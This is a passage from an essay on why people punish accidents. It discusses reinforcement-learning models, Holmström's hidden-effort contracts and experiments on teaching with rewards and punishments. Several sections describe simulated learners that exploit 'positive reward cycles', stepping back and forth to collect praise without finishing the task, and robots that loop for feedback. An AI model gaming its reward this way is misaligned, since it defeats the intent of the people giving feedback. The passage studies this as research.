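The other is that a culprit can exploit someone who punishes only when it will work. If a flatmate never washes up and shrugs off every complaint, someone who complains only when it does some good will soon give up, and the flatmate will have won by refusing to learn. This doesn't work against someone who gets angry every time, however useless it seems. Such a person may have a few pointless rows, but the flatmate can't hope to outlast them and might as well do the dishes. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, model this kind of contest as a game between a thief and a victim, in which both players can gain from being flexible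 and from being rigid.

The case for stubborn punishment is hard to reconcile with the evidence that people partly excuse what a culprit couldn't help. A punisher who made no exceptions would punish someone for dropping a plate during a seizure. To be useful, punishers would have to keep punishing people who won't learn but spare people who can't, and those who won't have a reason to pretend they can't. People may manage this by trusting only excuses that are hard to fake, but that rule is more discerning than punishing without exception.

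Some evidence also suggests that punishers notice whether punishment works. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* describes an experiment in which players paid into a common fund, and accidents could make a player's actual contribution differ from the intended one. People gave more weight to the actual contribution when deciding whether to fine someone, and to the intended contribution when deciding whether to exclude them. Martin and Cushman found the same division between fining a partner and switching to another one. But the type of punishment people chose also depended on whether earlier punishment had changed the punished player's contributions. This supports the idea that punishment is for changing behaviour, but it also makes it harder to explain away pointless punishments as the product of a rule that ignores results.

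Retribution may also serve more than one purpose. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) compares people in a small-scale society with a Western sample and finds that the desire for retribution tracks both what would deter the offender and what would compensate the victim. Compensation matters for moral luck because someone who throws a stone and breaks your window owes you for the window, while someone who throws the same stone and misses owes you nothing. If retribution partly tracks what the culprit owes, people will punish the unlucky thrower more, even if nobody learns anything from the extra punishment.

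### Fining someone for the fair die

A more specific objection is that, in the dice game, fining someone who picked the fair die teaches nothing useful. Martin and Cushman concede this and attribute such fines to an urge that is useful in other situations.

In the $4 version of the game, the selfish die pays the roller $4 two times in three and $2 otherwise, for an average of $3.33. The fair die has the opposite odds and pays an average of $2.67. A roller who cares only about money will therefore choose the selfish die, which pays 67 cents more on average.

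Now suppose the responder takes $2 from the roller after every selfish split, whichever die produced it. Every roll then leaves the roller with $2, so the selfish die is no longer worth more. A single fine can still teach the wrong lesson if the roller chose well, but consistently fining people for selfish results gives them a better incentive than never fining them.

A fine for the choice itself works better. If the responder takes $2 whenever the roller picks the selfish die, that die is worth an average of $1.33 and the fair die is still worth $2.67. The roller now has a clear reason to choose the fair die, and nobody who chooses it ever pays a fine. (The calculation assumes that every fine takes effect, as few did in the experiment.)

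The objection is therefore strong when the punisher can see the choice, but much weaker when the choice is hidden. The responders in the game could see it, which is why Martin and Cushman need to say that people overextend a useful habit. The habit would make sense if people have mostly dealt with partners whose choices they couldn't see. But Martin and Cushman don't say how much evidence of a good choice should override the habit, so it is hard to tell an overextended habit from one that never had anything to do with teaching.

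### Do people learn better when others punish results?

In a talk reported by The Hindu, Cushman summed up the theory by saying that "the way we punish is matched with the way we happen to learn". The experiments on control, forgetting and onlookers all concern how people punish, so showing a match also requires measuring how people learn.

Cushman's games of dice and darts were meant to find out whether people learn better from punishment for results or for intentions. The US National Science Foundation awarded Brown University $84,987 for the project, which ran from September 2012 to August 2014. The proposal on Grantome says the answer "will determine the optimal punishment strategy".

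The project was also supposed to compare harmful acts, such as poisoning someone, with harmful omissions, such as failing to warn someone about poison. People tend to punish acts more. Cushman wanted to know whether people also learn more when they are punished for acts. If so, this would be a second, separate case of punishment matching learning.

The final report gives neither result. It describes people who paid to punish unlucky rolls, people who ignored accidents when choosing partners, and people who punished accidents less when the culprit had no control. It doesn't mention how well anyone learned from punishment, or whether the experiments on learning took place. It nevertheless concludes that the findings help explain the origins of punishment.

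Martin and Cushman's two papers don't fill the gap, because their dice game measured how responders treated rollers and their stories had no learners. In discussing the stories, Martin and Cushman state that punishing outcomes will generally lead people who cause bad outcomes to change for the better, which is the premise the games were meant to test.

The answer may well differ between dice and darts. A dart player can aim at the right part of the board and still throw carelessly. If punishment depends only on where she aims, she has no reason to throw more carefully. Punishing her for where the dart lands gives her a reason to practise, although it will sometimes punish a good throw that was unlucky. A dice player controls only which die she rolls, and rolling it carefully will not improve the result. Punishing her choice of die therefore teaches her everything that punishing the result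 could, and does so more reliably.

Most everyday accidents are probably more like darts than dice. The child with the plates can hold them more firmly or walk more slowly, but a parent in the next room can't see either. If people learn better from punishment for results in darts but not in dice, the theory would have good support in the cases that matter most to it, and dice games would be a poor test of whether punishing bad luck has benefits. If they learn worse in both, it would be hard to argue that people punish accidents because doing so teaches.

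## What does a reinforcement learner take from outcome-based punishment?

Without measurements of how people learn from punishment for results, the best evidence comes from formal models, which let us calculate what a learner would take from each kind of punishment. In these models, a learner punished for results learns the right lesson on average, but it learns slowly, and one unlucky punishment can turn it away from the better policy.

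### Two trips or one tall stack

Suppose the child who sets the table breaks a plate on 2% of evenings if she follows the careful policy of always making two trips, and on 10% of evenings if she follows the careless policy of always carrying one tall stack. Her parents are in the next room and can't see how she carries the plates, so they punish each breakage and nothing else. If each punishment is a reward of −1, her average reward per evening is −0.02 under the careful policy and −0.10 under the careless one. The punishments therefore favor the careful policy, even though her parents can't see which one she follows.

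The second trip also takes effort, which the child would rather avoid. The table shows the average total of her effort and punishment per evening.

| Effort of the second trip | Two trips | Tall stack | Cheaper for the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Two trips |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | Two trips |
| 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | Tall stack |

If the family also loses 1 when a plate breaks, these are the right choices. Making two trips saves the family 0.08 an evening, which is worth 0.05 of effort but not 0.09. The child can learn which choice is right even if nobody knows how often plates break. Her parents could get the same result by scolding her for carrying a tall stack only if they knew the breakage rates for one trip and for two, and how much she minds walking back to the kitchen.

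However, the total punishment has to match the harm, and it may not when several people punish the same act. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) models players on a grid who each cooperate with their four neighbours or take advantage of them. A player who takes advantage receives a separate penalty from every neighbour who decides to punish. If both parents punish each broken plate by 1, the child loses an average of 0.20 an evening by carrying the tall stack. She loses only 0.13 by making two trips, including 0.09 for the effort of the second trip, so she makes two trips even though the extra care isn't worth it.

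### How many evenings it takes

The averages don't show how much depends on luck. On most evenings the child breaks nothing, whichever way she carries the plates. After ten evenings of each policy, there is a 28% chance that she has broken nothing and has no punishments to compare.

A standard calculation shows how long she needs. When something happens with probability $p$, its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuates, is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.0196 for the careful policy and 0.09 for the careless one. After $n$ evenings of each, the difference between the two average penalties has a standard error of

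$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0196 + 0.09}{n}}.$$

The standard error is roughly how far the observed difference typically falls from the true one by chance. People often take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For the true difference of 0.08 to equal two standard errors, $n$ has to be 4 × 0.1096 / 0.0064, or about 69. The child therefore needs 69 evenings of each policy, or more than four months of setting the table. By then she can expect to have broken about one plate with two trips and seven with the tall stack.

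Harsher punishment doesn't speed this up. Raising the penalty for each breakage from 1 to 10 makes both the gap between the policies and the fluctuations ten times larger.

She needs even longer to learn which policy is better if being careful takes effort. If the second trip takes 0.05 of effort, the policies differ by only 0.03 and she needs about 490 evenings of each. At 0.09 they differ by 0.01 and she needs nearly 4,400 of each, or 24 years in all. But the wrong policy would then lose her only 0.01 an evening, so the choice hardly matters.

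Now suppose a parent can glimpse the child through the door and scolds her for carrying a tall stack, whatever happens to the plates. The parent misreads what she is doing one evening in ten, at random, and therefore scolds her on 90% of evenings with the tall stack and 10% of evenings with two trips. The same calculation gives a little over one evening of each policy, so two evenings of each are enough.

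The parent can see the policy much less accurately than this and the child will still learn faster than from punishment based on results. If the parent were wrong about the policy 41% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss, the child would need only 60 evenings of each policy to learn from the scoldings. If punishers can see the policy at all, punishing based on it usually works better than punishing based on the result, even when they see the result more clearly.

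A parent's random mistakes cancel out over many evenings, but consistent ones don't. Suppose the parent believes that slow walking keeps plates safe, and so scolds the child for two brisk trips but not for creeping along with a tall stack. More scoldings make the child surer of the wrong lesson, even though the parent's belief has no effect on how often plates break.

Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between variance and bias. Variance is the error that comes from chance, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Bias is a consistent error, which doesn't shrink. The expected squared error of an average over $n$ trials is

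$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}.$$

Suppose the misled parent's scoldings make the tall stack look better by 0.02, when it is really worse by 0.08. The bias is 0.10, so the squared error never falls below 0.01. Judging by broken plates is unbiased, and its squared error after $n$ evenings of each policy is 0.1096/$n$, which falls below 0.01 at 11 evenings. Judging by results therefore soon becomes more accurate than a parent who is consistently misled, though it is much less accurate than one who is only careless.

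Results can also mislead consistently in one direction. If the child hides the pieces whenever she has used the tall stack, her parents will punish too few of those breakages, and the tall stack will look safer than it is.

### Keeping the lesson and removing the luck

Most of what the child experiences as punishment reflects luck rather than her choice of policy. Let $R$ be her penalty on a given evening and $a$ the policy she used. The total variance splits into two parts:

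$$\text{Var}(R) = E[\text{Var}(R \mid a)] + \text{Var}(E[R \mid a]).$$

The first part is the average variation within each policy, which is due to luck. The second is the variation between the two policies' average penalties, which is what she needs to learn. If she uses each policy half the time, the first part is 0.0548 and the second is 0.0016, so luck makes up 97% of the variation in her punishments.

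A parent who knew the breakage rates could remove all of that luck by giving the child a penalty each evening of 0.02 for two trips or 0.10 for the tall stack, whether or not anything broke. The first part of the variance would then be zero and the second would be unchanged. The average penalty for each policy would stay the same, so the child would still find out when the second trip is worth the effort, but she would need to try each policy for only one evening.

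Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give a similar example in *Social is special*, an analysis of how people teach with reward and punishment. Bees are usually absent from a hive but extremely unpleasant when present, so a child who reaches in will usually learn that it is harmless before eventually being stung. A parent can "smooth over" this luck by scolding the child mildly every time, even when there are no bees. If bees are present one time in ten and a sting counts as −1, the average reward for reaching in is −0.1, and a scolding of that size teaches the child this sooner than waiting for a sting would.

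Strictly speaking, the parent would also have to console the child after a sting. Otherwise the child would suffer the full sting on top of all the scoldings, and the hive would seem worse than it is. Too much caution does little harm around beehives, but it could matter for something the child ought to do sometimes.

To remove the luck, the parent has to know roughly how often the bees are home, which isn't necessary for punishing results. An experienced beekeeper will know, but someone who has just found a hive in the garden may guess badly and teach the child the wrong value. Ho and colleagues also think that mild scolding is a roundabout way to teach if the child treats it like any other unpleasant experience and not as a message.

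### One unlucky evening

So far the child has kept a perfect record of every evening. A model-free learner has only its current stored values, which it updates by the rule from the earlier example of the scolding. Computer scientists usually write it with $Q$ for the value of an action:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

Here $r$ is again the latest reward and $\alpha$ the learning rate, which is 0.1 for the players in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*.

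Suppose the child learns at a rate of 0.3 and starts with the correct values, −0.02 for two trips and −0.10 for the tall stack. One evening she makes two trips and breaks a plate anyway. The value of two trips falls to

$$-0.02 + 0.3 \times (-1 + 0.02) = -0.314.$$

The next evening she tries the tall stack and nothing breaks. Its value rises to

$$-0.10 + 0.3 \times (0 + 0.10) = -0.07.$$

She had the right values to begin with, and two evenings of punishment by results have reversed them.

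At this learning rate, the last ten uses of a method account for about 97% of its stored value, so the child can never draw on the 69 she needs. She would need a learning rate of about 0.03 to average out luck as well as a record of 69 evenings would, but she would then be slow to notice a real change, such as a new set of heavier plates.

The reversal may also last. While the child carries the tall stack, she learns nothing new about making two trips, so the value of two trips stays at −0.314. If she breaks a plate carrying the tall stack the next evening, the value of that method drops to −0.349 and she goes back to two trips. With only two methods, she will eventually return to the careful one if plates keep breaking.

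She may not go back to making two trips if she can refuse to set the table. Suppose refusing always earns her a cross look, worth −0.2. Once a plate has broken with each method, she values both below −0.2, so refusing looks best. Each refusal then brings exactly the penalty she expects, so she has no reason to change her mind and never sets the table again, even though the average penalty for making two trips would be only 0.02 an evening.

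Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. They suggest that caution and resistance to change, which people usually explain as traits of a person or an organisation, can also arise because learning from experience restricts what a learner goes on to experience.

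The effect depends on which mistakes the child discovers. If she thinks too well of the tall stack, she will keep using it and soon learn she was wrong, but if she thinks too badly of making two trips, she will avoid them and won't find out. According to *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), experiments on individuals support the effect well, and psychologists have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. The paper also extends the theory by showing that trying an option less often, even without avoiding it completely, is enough to bias a learner's opinion of it.

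Trying things at random helps, but it can take a long time. The players in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* explore 1% of the time. If the child did the same with three options, she would make two trips about once every 300 evenings. She would need two safe evenings to see that making two trips is better than refusing, which would take around 600 evenings.

The hot stove effect is less damaging to the teaching theory than this example suggests, because the careless policy causes breakages five times as often as the careful one. A child so forgetful that she switches methods after every breakage would make two trips for 50 evenings on average before switching, and carry the tall stack for only 10. She would therefore be careful five-sixths of the time, without remembering anything beyond the last evening. Punishing results can teach even a very crude learner something useful, as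 long as she can't give up the task.

The effect may also help explain why people mostly ignore accidents when they choose partners, as in Martin and Cushman's dice game. Someone who fines a good partner for one unlucky roll but stays will see the good rolls that follow, which someone who leaves would miss.

### Learners that adjust their chances

Some reinforcement learners store no values for actions. They adjust the probabilities with which they act, and developers use relatives of this method to train language models. Let $\theta$ be a number that determines how likely the learner is to choose each action $a$, and write that probability as $\pi_\theta(a)$. If $J$ is the average reward, the policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to change $\theta$:

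$$\nabla_\theta J = E\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward that follows the action, so a penalty makes $R$ negative. The other factor is the change in $\theta$ that would make the chosen action more likely. A punishment therefore makes whatever the learner just did less likely, and a larger punishment reduces that likelihood more.

The square brackets contain what the learner can calculate from one evening. The $E$ stands for an average over which action the learner chooses by chance and what happens afterwards, when luck can affect the result.

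Suppose the child is equally likely to make two trips or carry the tall stack, and $\theta$ acts through the usual S-shaped curve for choices between two options. The second factor is then +0.5 for two trips and −0.5 for the tall stack. In 100 typical evenings, she makes two trips 50 times and breaks one plate, and the punishment pushes her towards the tall stack by 0.5. She carries the tall stack 50 times and breaks five plates, and those punishments push her towards two trips by 2.5. One punishment in six pushes her the wrong way, but the net push is still 2.0 towards two trips.

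Her parents could instead give the average penalty for each method every evening. Fifty penalties of 0.02 would push her towards the tall stack by 0.5 in all, and fifty penalties of 0.10 would push her towards two trips by 2.5, the same totals as before. The formula averages over luck, so it gives the same direction with or without it. But the variance of the nightly pushes would fall to about a sixteenth, so she could learn from far fewer evenings.

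This kind of learner never completely stops making two trips after a bad evening, so it is less likely to get stuck with the other method, but it can still be slow to recover. If a run of bad luck leaves it making two trips only 1% of the time, the average update back towards two trips is about 25 times smaller than when it used both methods equally often.

### When effort is hidden

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out how much weight to give results when nobody can see how much care a person took. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), an employer hires a worker whose effort she can't observe, and the result depends on both effort and chance. A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to make an effort. Pay that depends on results gives him a reason, but it also exposes him to luck, which he dislikes, so the employer has to compensate him for the risk. The best contract balances incentive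 against risk by moving pay away from the fixed wage in proportion to how strongly the result suggests that he did or didn't make the effort.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a version with only two levels of effort, high and low:

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right].$$

Here $s(x)$ is the worker's pay after result $x$, and $u'$ is how much a little more money would be worth to him. The left side increases with his pay, because extra money matters less to someone who has more of it. The terms $f_H(x)$ and $f_L(x)$ are the probabilities of that result under high and low effort, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants.

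A plate is five times as likely to break with the tall stack as with two trips, so after a breakage the bracketed term is 1 − 5 = −4. After a safe evening it is 1 − 0.90/0.98, or about 0.08. The best scheme for the child therefore combines a large penalty for each breakage with a tiny bonus for each safe evening.

Holmström found it surprising that the employer in this scheme doesn't use the result to work out whether the worker made an effort, although she appears to. She already knows that he worked hard, because the contract gives him a reason to. A bad result can therefore only be bad luck, but she has to penalise it anyway, because otherwise the contract would give him no reason to work hard next time. This is a reason to punish people for bad luck even when nobody suspects them of carelessness, provided that others really can't observe how careful they are.

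Holmström's informativeness principle limits when punishment should depend on outcomes. An extra piece of information belongs in the contract if and only if it adds something about what the person did. If the parents can see exactly how the child carries the plates, a breakage adds nothing and should not affect her punishment. The same is true of the roll in Cushman's dice games, because the other player could see which die the roller had chosen.

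A breakage does add information if the parents' view of what the child did is imperfect. Suppose a parent who is right nine times out of ten thinks the child made two trips, and had no reason beforehand to expect one method over the other. The chance that she actually carried the tall stack is 10%, but it rises to 36% if a plate has broken.

The principle also applies to the severity of the harm. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes. The insurer should then charge the householder a fixed amount after any burglary, to encourage people to lock their doors, and cover the rest of the loss, however large.

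The drunk drivers are in much the same position. A crash is evidence of dangerous driving, so when nobody can see how they drove, the principle supports punishing a driver who crashes more than one who gets home safely. But whether the car hits a tree or a child usually reveals little more about the driving. The puzzle was why the driver who kills a child should be punished more than the one who hits a tree, and the principle gives no reason for this unless the driver who killed the child was probably going faster.

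At the other extreme, some bad results carry no information about effort. Holmström thinks farm workers should not be responsible for the loss if a natural disaster destroys a crop. A plate dropped during a seizure is similar, because taking more care would not have saved it.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result about hidden effort. But Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb argue that a less volatile measure of performance can weaken the incentive to work, and that the gain from precision can fall towards zero, which might justify paying people for luck.

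Holmström's worker also differs from the child in two ways. He dislikes risk, which Holmström has to assume because a worker who didn't mind risk could bear the whole result himself. He also knows the contract in advance and chooses accordingly, whereas the child has to discover what her parents punish. Luck troubles the worker because he dislikes risk, but it slows a reinforcement learner's learning even if the learner cares only about its average reward.

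### Stubborn victims and flexible thieves

The child's parents follow a fixed rule, but real punishers also learn. If punishing is tiresome and doesn't seem to help, they may stop. Morris and colleagues studied this problem in their game between a thief and a victim, using evolutionary analysis, simulations of reinforcement learners and an experiment with people.

*Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, an earlier version by MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), shows how learning and evolution can interact. The agents use Q-learning, a common method that extends the update above to include later rewards. Objective rewards, such as stolen goods, determine how many offspring an agent has. What it learns to do depends on subjective rewards, which evolve by natural selection. An agent might therefore inherit something like a taste for revenge, even though revenge brings it no goods.

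Some invented payoffs show why such a taste could be useful. Suppose a theft transfers 2 points from the victim to the thief, and if the victim retaliates, the victim loses 1 more point and the thief loses 3. A victim who attends only to immediate losses will learn to ignore thefts, since ignoring them loses nothing more, and the thief will keep gaining 2 points each time.

If the victim also gets a subjective reward of 2 from revenge, retaliating has a total subjective reward of +1. That is better than ignoring the theft, so the victim never learns to stop retaliating. A thief who has always got away with stealing values it at 2, but now loses 1 with each theft. At a learning rate of 0.3, the value of stealing falls to 1.1, 0.47, 0.03 and then −0.28, so the thief gives up after four thefts. By then the victim has lost 4 by retaliating, but avoids losing 2 for every later theft that doesn't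 happen.

MacGlashan and colleagues found that simulated agents typically evolved a bias to punish thieves that was too strong to unlearn. The agents also evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak enough to unlearn quickly, so they could learn to steal only from victims who didn't retaliate. People in a behavioural experiment were similarly flexible about stealing and stubborn about punishing.

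It is not obvious why the victims should be the stubborn ones, since a thief who never gave up could also wear down a flexible victim. Morris and colleagues point out that flexibility helps either player adapt to different opponents, but in a competitive game it can also lead a player to learn systematically worse behaviour. They conclude that the balance between these effects depends on how learning proceeds in the particular game. In the stealing game, timing is probably part of the reason the victims are the stubborn ones. A thief feels the retaliation at once, whereas a victim who punishes loses reward at once and benefits only later, so it is harder to learn to punish than to stop stealing.

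The simulation supports part of the teaching theory. It shows that natural selection can produce agents who keep punishing without calculating whether it will work, precisely because the agents they punish can learn. But every theft in the game is deliberate, so the simulation doesn't show whether agents would also evolve to punish accidental harm. To test the theory of moral luck, the game would need accidents, and victims who sometimes can't tell an accident from a theft.

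Engineers can also build agents that adjust to whether punishment works. The agents in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) punish worse behaviour more severely, but become less likely to punish a partner if earlier punishments haven't reduced its bad behaviour. They start by assuming that punishment works, and they stay willing to punish when bad behaviour is already very rare, since punishment may be what keeps it rare. Punishing less when it doesn't work keeps them from wasting punishment on partners who won't change, although a partner willing to endure the early punishments might outlast them.

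A flexible punisher has more trouble with accidents, because luck makes it hard to tell whether punishment has worked. Suppose the child switches from the tall stack to two trips after a scolding, and her parents compare the ten evenings before the switch with the ten after. There is a 42% chance that they will see no fall in the number of broken plates, in which case they may stop punishing her just after the punishment has worked.

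## What kind of learner do people assume when they reward and punish?

Ho, Cushman and colleagues found in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that people mostly give feedback as if the learner will work out what they mean by it. In the models of the child with the plates, a scolding is only a loss, which she learns to avoid as she would avoid a bee sting. The finding complicates the teaching theory of moral luck, because a child who can work out that she should carry fewer plates could learn it from a scolding on any evening, whether or not a plate breaks.

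### Praise as reward and praise as information

A father wants his daughter to share her toys, so he praises her when she shares and scolds her when she doesn't. Ho and colleagues used this example in 2017 to distinguish two ways of learning from praise.

The daughter might treat praise as a reward in itself, like sweets, and share in order to get it. Ho and colleagues call this *reward feedback*. She might instead treat praise as information about the value of sharing, which they call *value feedback*. Her father seems to think that sharing leads to something good, perhaps lasting friendships, so she raises her own estimate of its value before she has seen any benefit.

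The difference matters once her father leaves the room. Suppose praise counts as 1 and sharing has reached a stored value of 1. If she shares to collect praise and learns at a rate of 0.3, the value of sharing falls to 0.7 the first time she shares without being praised, then to 0.49 and 0.34. This decline, which psychologists call extinction, brings the value to 0.03 after ten unpraised shares, leaving her little reason to share.

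If a child takes her father's praise for sharing as information, she learns nothing about sharing from his absence. He has not said that sharing is a bad idea, so her estimate of how good it is doesn't change. Her estimate may still fall if she shares for a long time and nothing good comes of it, but by then she has had a chance to make some friends.

She might also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. Reinforcement learning normally treats rewards as fixed and lets only values change. This makes sense for a creature that learns alone, since it could judge a new taste only by the tastes it already has and might end up enjoying something that harms it. A child has other people to go by. If the healthiest adults she knows love avocados, learning to love them would probably do her good. Ho and colleagues call this *reward update*, and it lets a learner adopt a teacher's goals as well as advice.

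Some evidence suggests that children read rewards and punishments as messages. In one experiment Ho and colleagues cite, children who got stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months after the rewards stopped. In another, boys aged 8 to 11 learned from praise or scolding whether to give away money they had won, and still behaved that way two weeks later. But the vegetable experiment worked with stickers as well as with praise, so lasting change doesn't prove that the children were reading a message. They may just have got used to the taste. Ho and colleagues accept that researchers have seldom studied these abilities with reward and punishment, and they draw much of their evidence from research on how children imitate.

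A child also learns more from each scolding if he treats it as information. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could get onto the kitchen counter and reach a knife. If he treats the scolding only as something unpleasant, he learns to avoid the chair. If he asks himself why she is upset, he may realize that the chair could have led him to the knife, and leave the knife alone however he might reach it. This would also help with credit assignment, which is working out which action the feedback is about. A child who breaks a plate while setting the table is unlikely to conclude that her mistake was offering to set it if she considers what her parents probably want.

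These advantages depend on the learner knowing which unpleasant events are messages and having some idea of what goes on in other people's minds. Ho and colleagues think this is why other animals so rarely teach by reward and punishment. Biologists have found few convincing cases of animals punishing cheats or correcting their young, though they expected many because animals learn very well from food and pain. One of the closest cases is the female cowbird, which answers some of a male's songs with a wing stroke, and he then sings those songs more often. Such teaching may be hard to spot in the wild, but its rarity would still be surprising if punishment taught every animal that dislikes pain.

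### A dog that backs up to be paid again

Any single reward could be either an incentive or a message. If you give a dog a biscuit for pressing a lever once, nobody can tell which you intended. It becomes possible to tell when the task takes several steps.

A virtual dog, for example, starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles and should get to a house at the top right. The path takes four steps, up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The owner gives the dog a biscuit, worth 1, for each correct step and does nothing when it steps back along the path.

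1. The dog takes three correct steps, collects three biscuits and stands next to the house.
2. If it goes in, it gets a fourth biscuit and the day ends.
3. If it steps back instead, it gets nothing, but its next step forward is a correct step and earns another biscuit.
4. It is now next to the house again, one biscuit better off, with the same choice as before.

This is a *positive reward cycle*, a loop that brings the learner back to where it was with a net gain. A dog that wants only biscuits will keep going round and never enter the house. Impatience doesn't solve the problem unless it is severe. Suppose a biscuit loses 10% of its worth for every step the dog has to wait. From the tile next to the house, going in is worth 1, while stepping back and forth forever is worth

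$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.81} \approx 4.7.$$

The owner can break the loop by making the house worth more than 4.7 biscuits, or by punishing each step back by as much as she rewards each step forward. Computer scientists generalise the second remedy by giving every position a score that rises towards the goal and setting the extra reward for each move equal to the change in score, so that the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard guarantee that extra rewards of this form, with an adjustment for delay, leave the best policy unchanged as long as the scores stay fixed.

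Suppose a teacher gives a dog a biscuit for each of three correct steps. If the dog takes the biscuits as messages that the steps were right, it has no reason to go back and repeat them. If it just wants biscuits, it may repeat the steps to get more. Positive reward cycles, which let a learner keep gaining reward by repeating the same actions, therefore reveal what a teacher expects of the learner. She has reason to avoid them only if she thinks the dog is collecting biscuits rather than trying to understand her.

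### What people do when they train the dog

In the first of Ho and colleagues' 2019 experiments, 39 people each watched 24 dogs take one step apiece, which covered every possible move on the grid. After each step, they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. The researchers scored the slider from −1 (shock) to 1 (treats).

Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would reward a dog for going round at least one loop. One such loop took the dog three steps along the path, down through the garden and back to the start. On average, participants' feedback for this loop added up to +1.20, more than the reward for a perfect step. Instead of guessing, the researchers asked participants how they thought a dog would weigh a scolding against praise. For example, 35 participants thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed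 by four praises than nothing at all.

Most participants used one of two strategies. Fifteen rewarded steps towards the house and punished all others, as someone sending messages would. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. This second strategy doesn't clearly fit either account, although these participants may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) first reported this experiment in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* and found only one participant whose feedback would suit a dog that collects biscuits.

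The mixed scale could have confused people, because shocks and treats might seem like incentives while scolding and praise seem like messages. A second group of 80 people used either a physical scale, which ran from a shock to a biscuit, or a verbal one. The change made almost no difference, as 36 of 40 people rewarded a loop with the physical scale and 35 of 40 did with the verbal scale.

To test whether people stop rewarding loops once a dog has learned the task, the researchers had 37 people each train a single dog over eight days. The dog was programmed to improve regardless of their feedback, and on the last day it walked the loop through the garden. The average total for the loop was still +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave a net reward. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average was then only +0.19, which could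 be due to chance.

The longer version is the best evidence for the view that people use feedback as an incentive, because participants stopped clearly rewarding this loop. But they did so by slowly reducing their praise for correct steps, which they never withdrew completely. Someone managing the dog's incentives could have made the loop unrewarding on the first day by punishing the dog more for entering the garden. A teacher who thinks the dog has understood would also be expected to praise it less over time.

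The last three experiments, with 180 people each, tested what teachers do when a learner exploits them. Each person spent ten days training one of six learning programs. Four of the programs collected reward, and two treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. One experiment presented the learner as a four-year-old boy called Alex instead of a dog, and he had to reach the bathroom without treading mud into a white carpet.

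People taught every program to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the programs that read messages to finish the task than the programs that collected reward. The programs that collected reward tended to walk up and down the path, collecting praise. Their teachers did not respond by reducing praise for steps along the path any more than the other teachers did. In the first of these experiments, they even gave slightly more of it to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

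A simulated teacher successfully taught all six programs by giving a high reward for entering the house by the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. The human teachers could have done the same, and they were told in the instructions that their bonus depended on how well the learner did.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using reward and punishment to communicate. The evidence that people don't design good incentives is very strong, but it doesn't establish that they expect the learner to read a message. They might also fail because designing incentives for a whole grid is difficult, and a teacher who sees a dog dithering on the path may not realise that her praise is the cause. Either way, maximising feedback from ordinary people is a poor goal for a learner.

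### Punishments that cost nothing

If punishments are messages, they shouldn't need to hurt. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* by comparing harmful punishments with harmless ones that still made a point. For instance, a flatmate who leaves your dirty pan outside your bedroom door does you no harm, but you understand his complaint.

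People expected the harmless punishments to work as well as the harmful ones, and in some situations preferred the harmless ones. *Punishment*, a 2020 abstract of the same research, also reports that people readily look for the message in a punishment and expect it to teach more when the message is easier to work out.

This is hard to explain if punishment works only by making bad behaviour less rewarding. But these findings are about what people expect, and people may be wrong about what changes behaviour. Parking fines, for example, presumably work partly because they cost money.

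People also seem to think that what a punishment teaches depends on how the recipient interprets it. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments aimed at what someone did with punishments aimed at the kind of person they are. When recipients mistook one for the other, participants predicted the recipients' future behaviour from what the recipients believed, not from the punishment they had actually received. This again concerns what observers predict, not how recipients actually behave.

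People can interpret a punishment in a way that reflects badly on the punisher. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes research in which participants read about an authority in an imaginary society. They judged how wrong an act was, and how just, selfish and biased the authority was, both before and after learning how the authority had punished someone. What they learned from the punishment depended on their earlier views of the authority and the act. *What people learn from punishment* argues that researchers can understand the effects of punishment only by considering both kinds of judgment together. For example, if a worker already thinks her manager is unfair and he fines her for an accident, she may learn a good deal about him but nothing about safety.

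Victims seem to want offenders to understand why they are being punished. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which victims' satisfaction with a punishment depended on this understanding. They also cite two studies in which people punished others without communicating anything, so a wish to send a message can't be the only motive.

### Feedback that depends on how good the learner already is

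Engineers who wanted people to train robots ran into the same problem. Early systems treated a person's feedback as ordinary reward, and the robots fell into loops or forgot what they had learned when their trainers stopped praising them.

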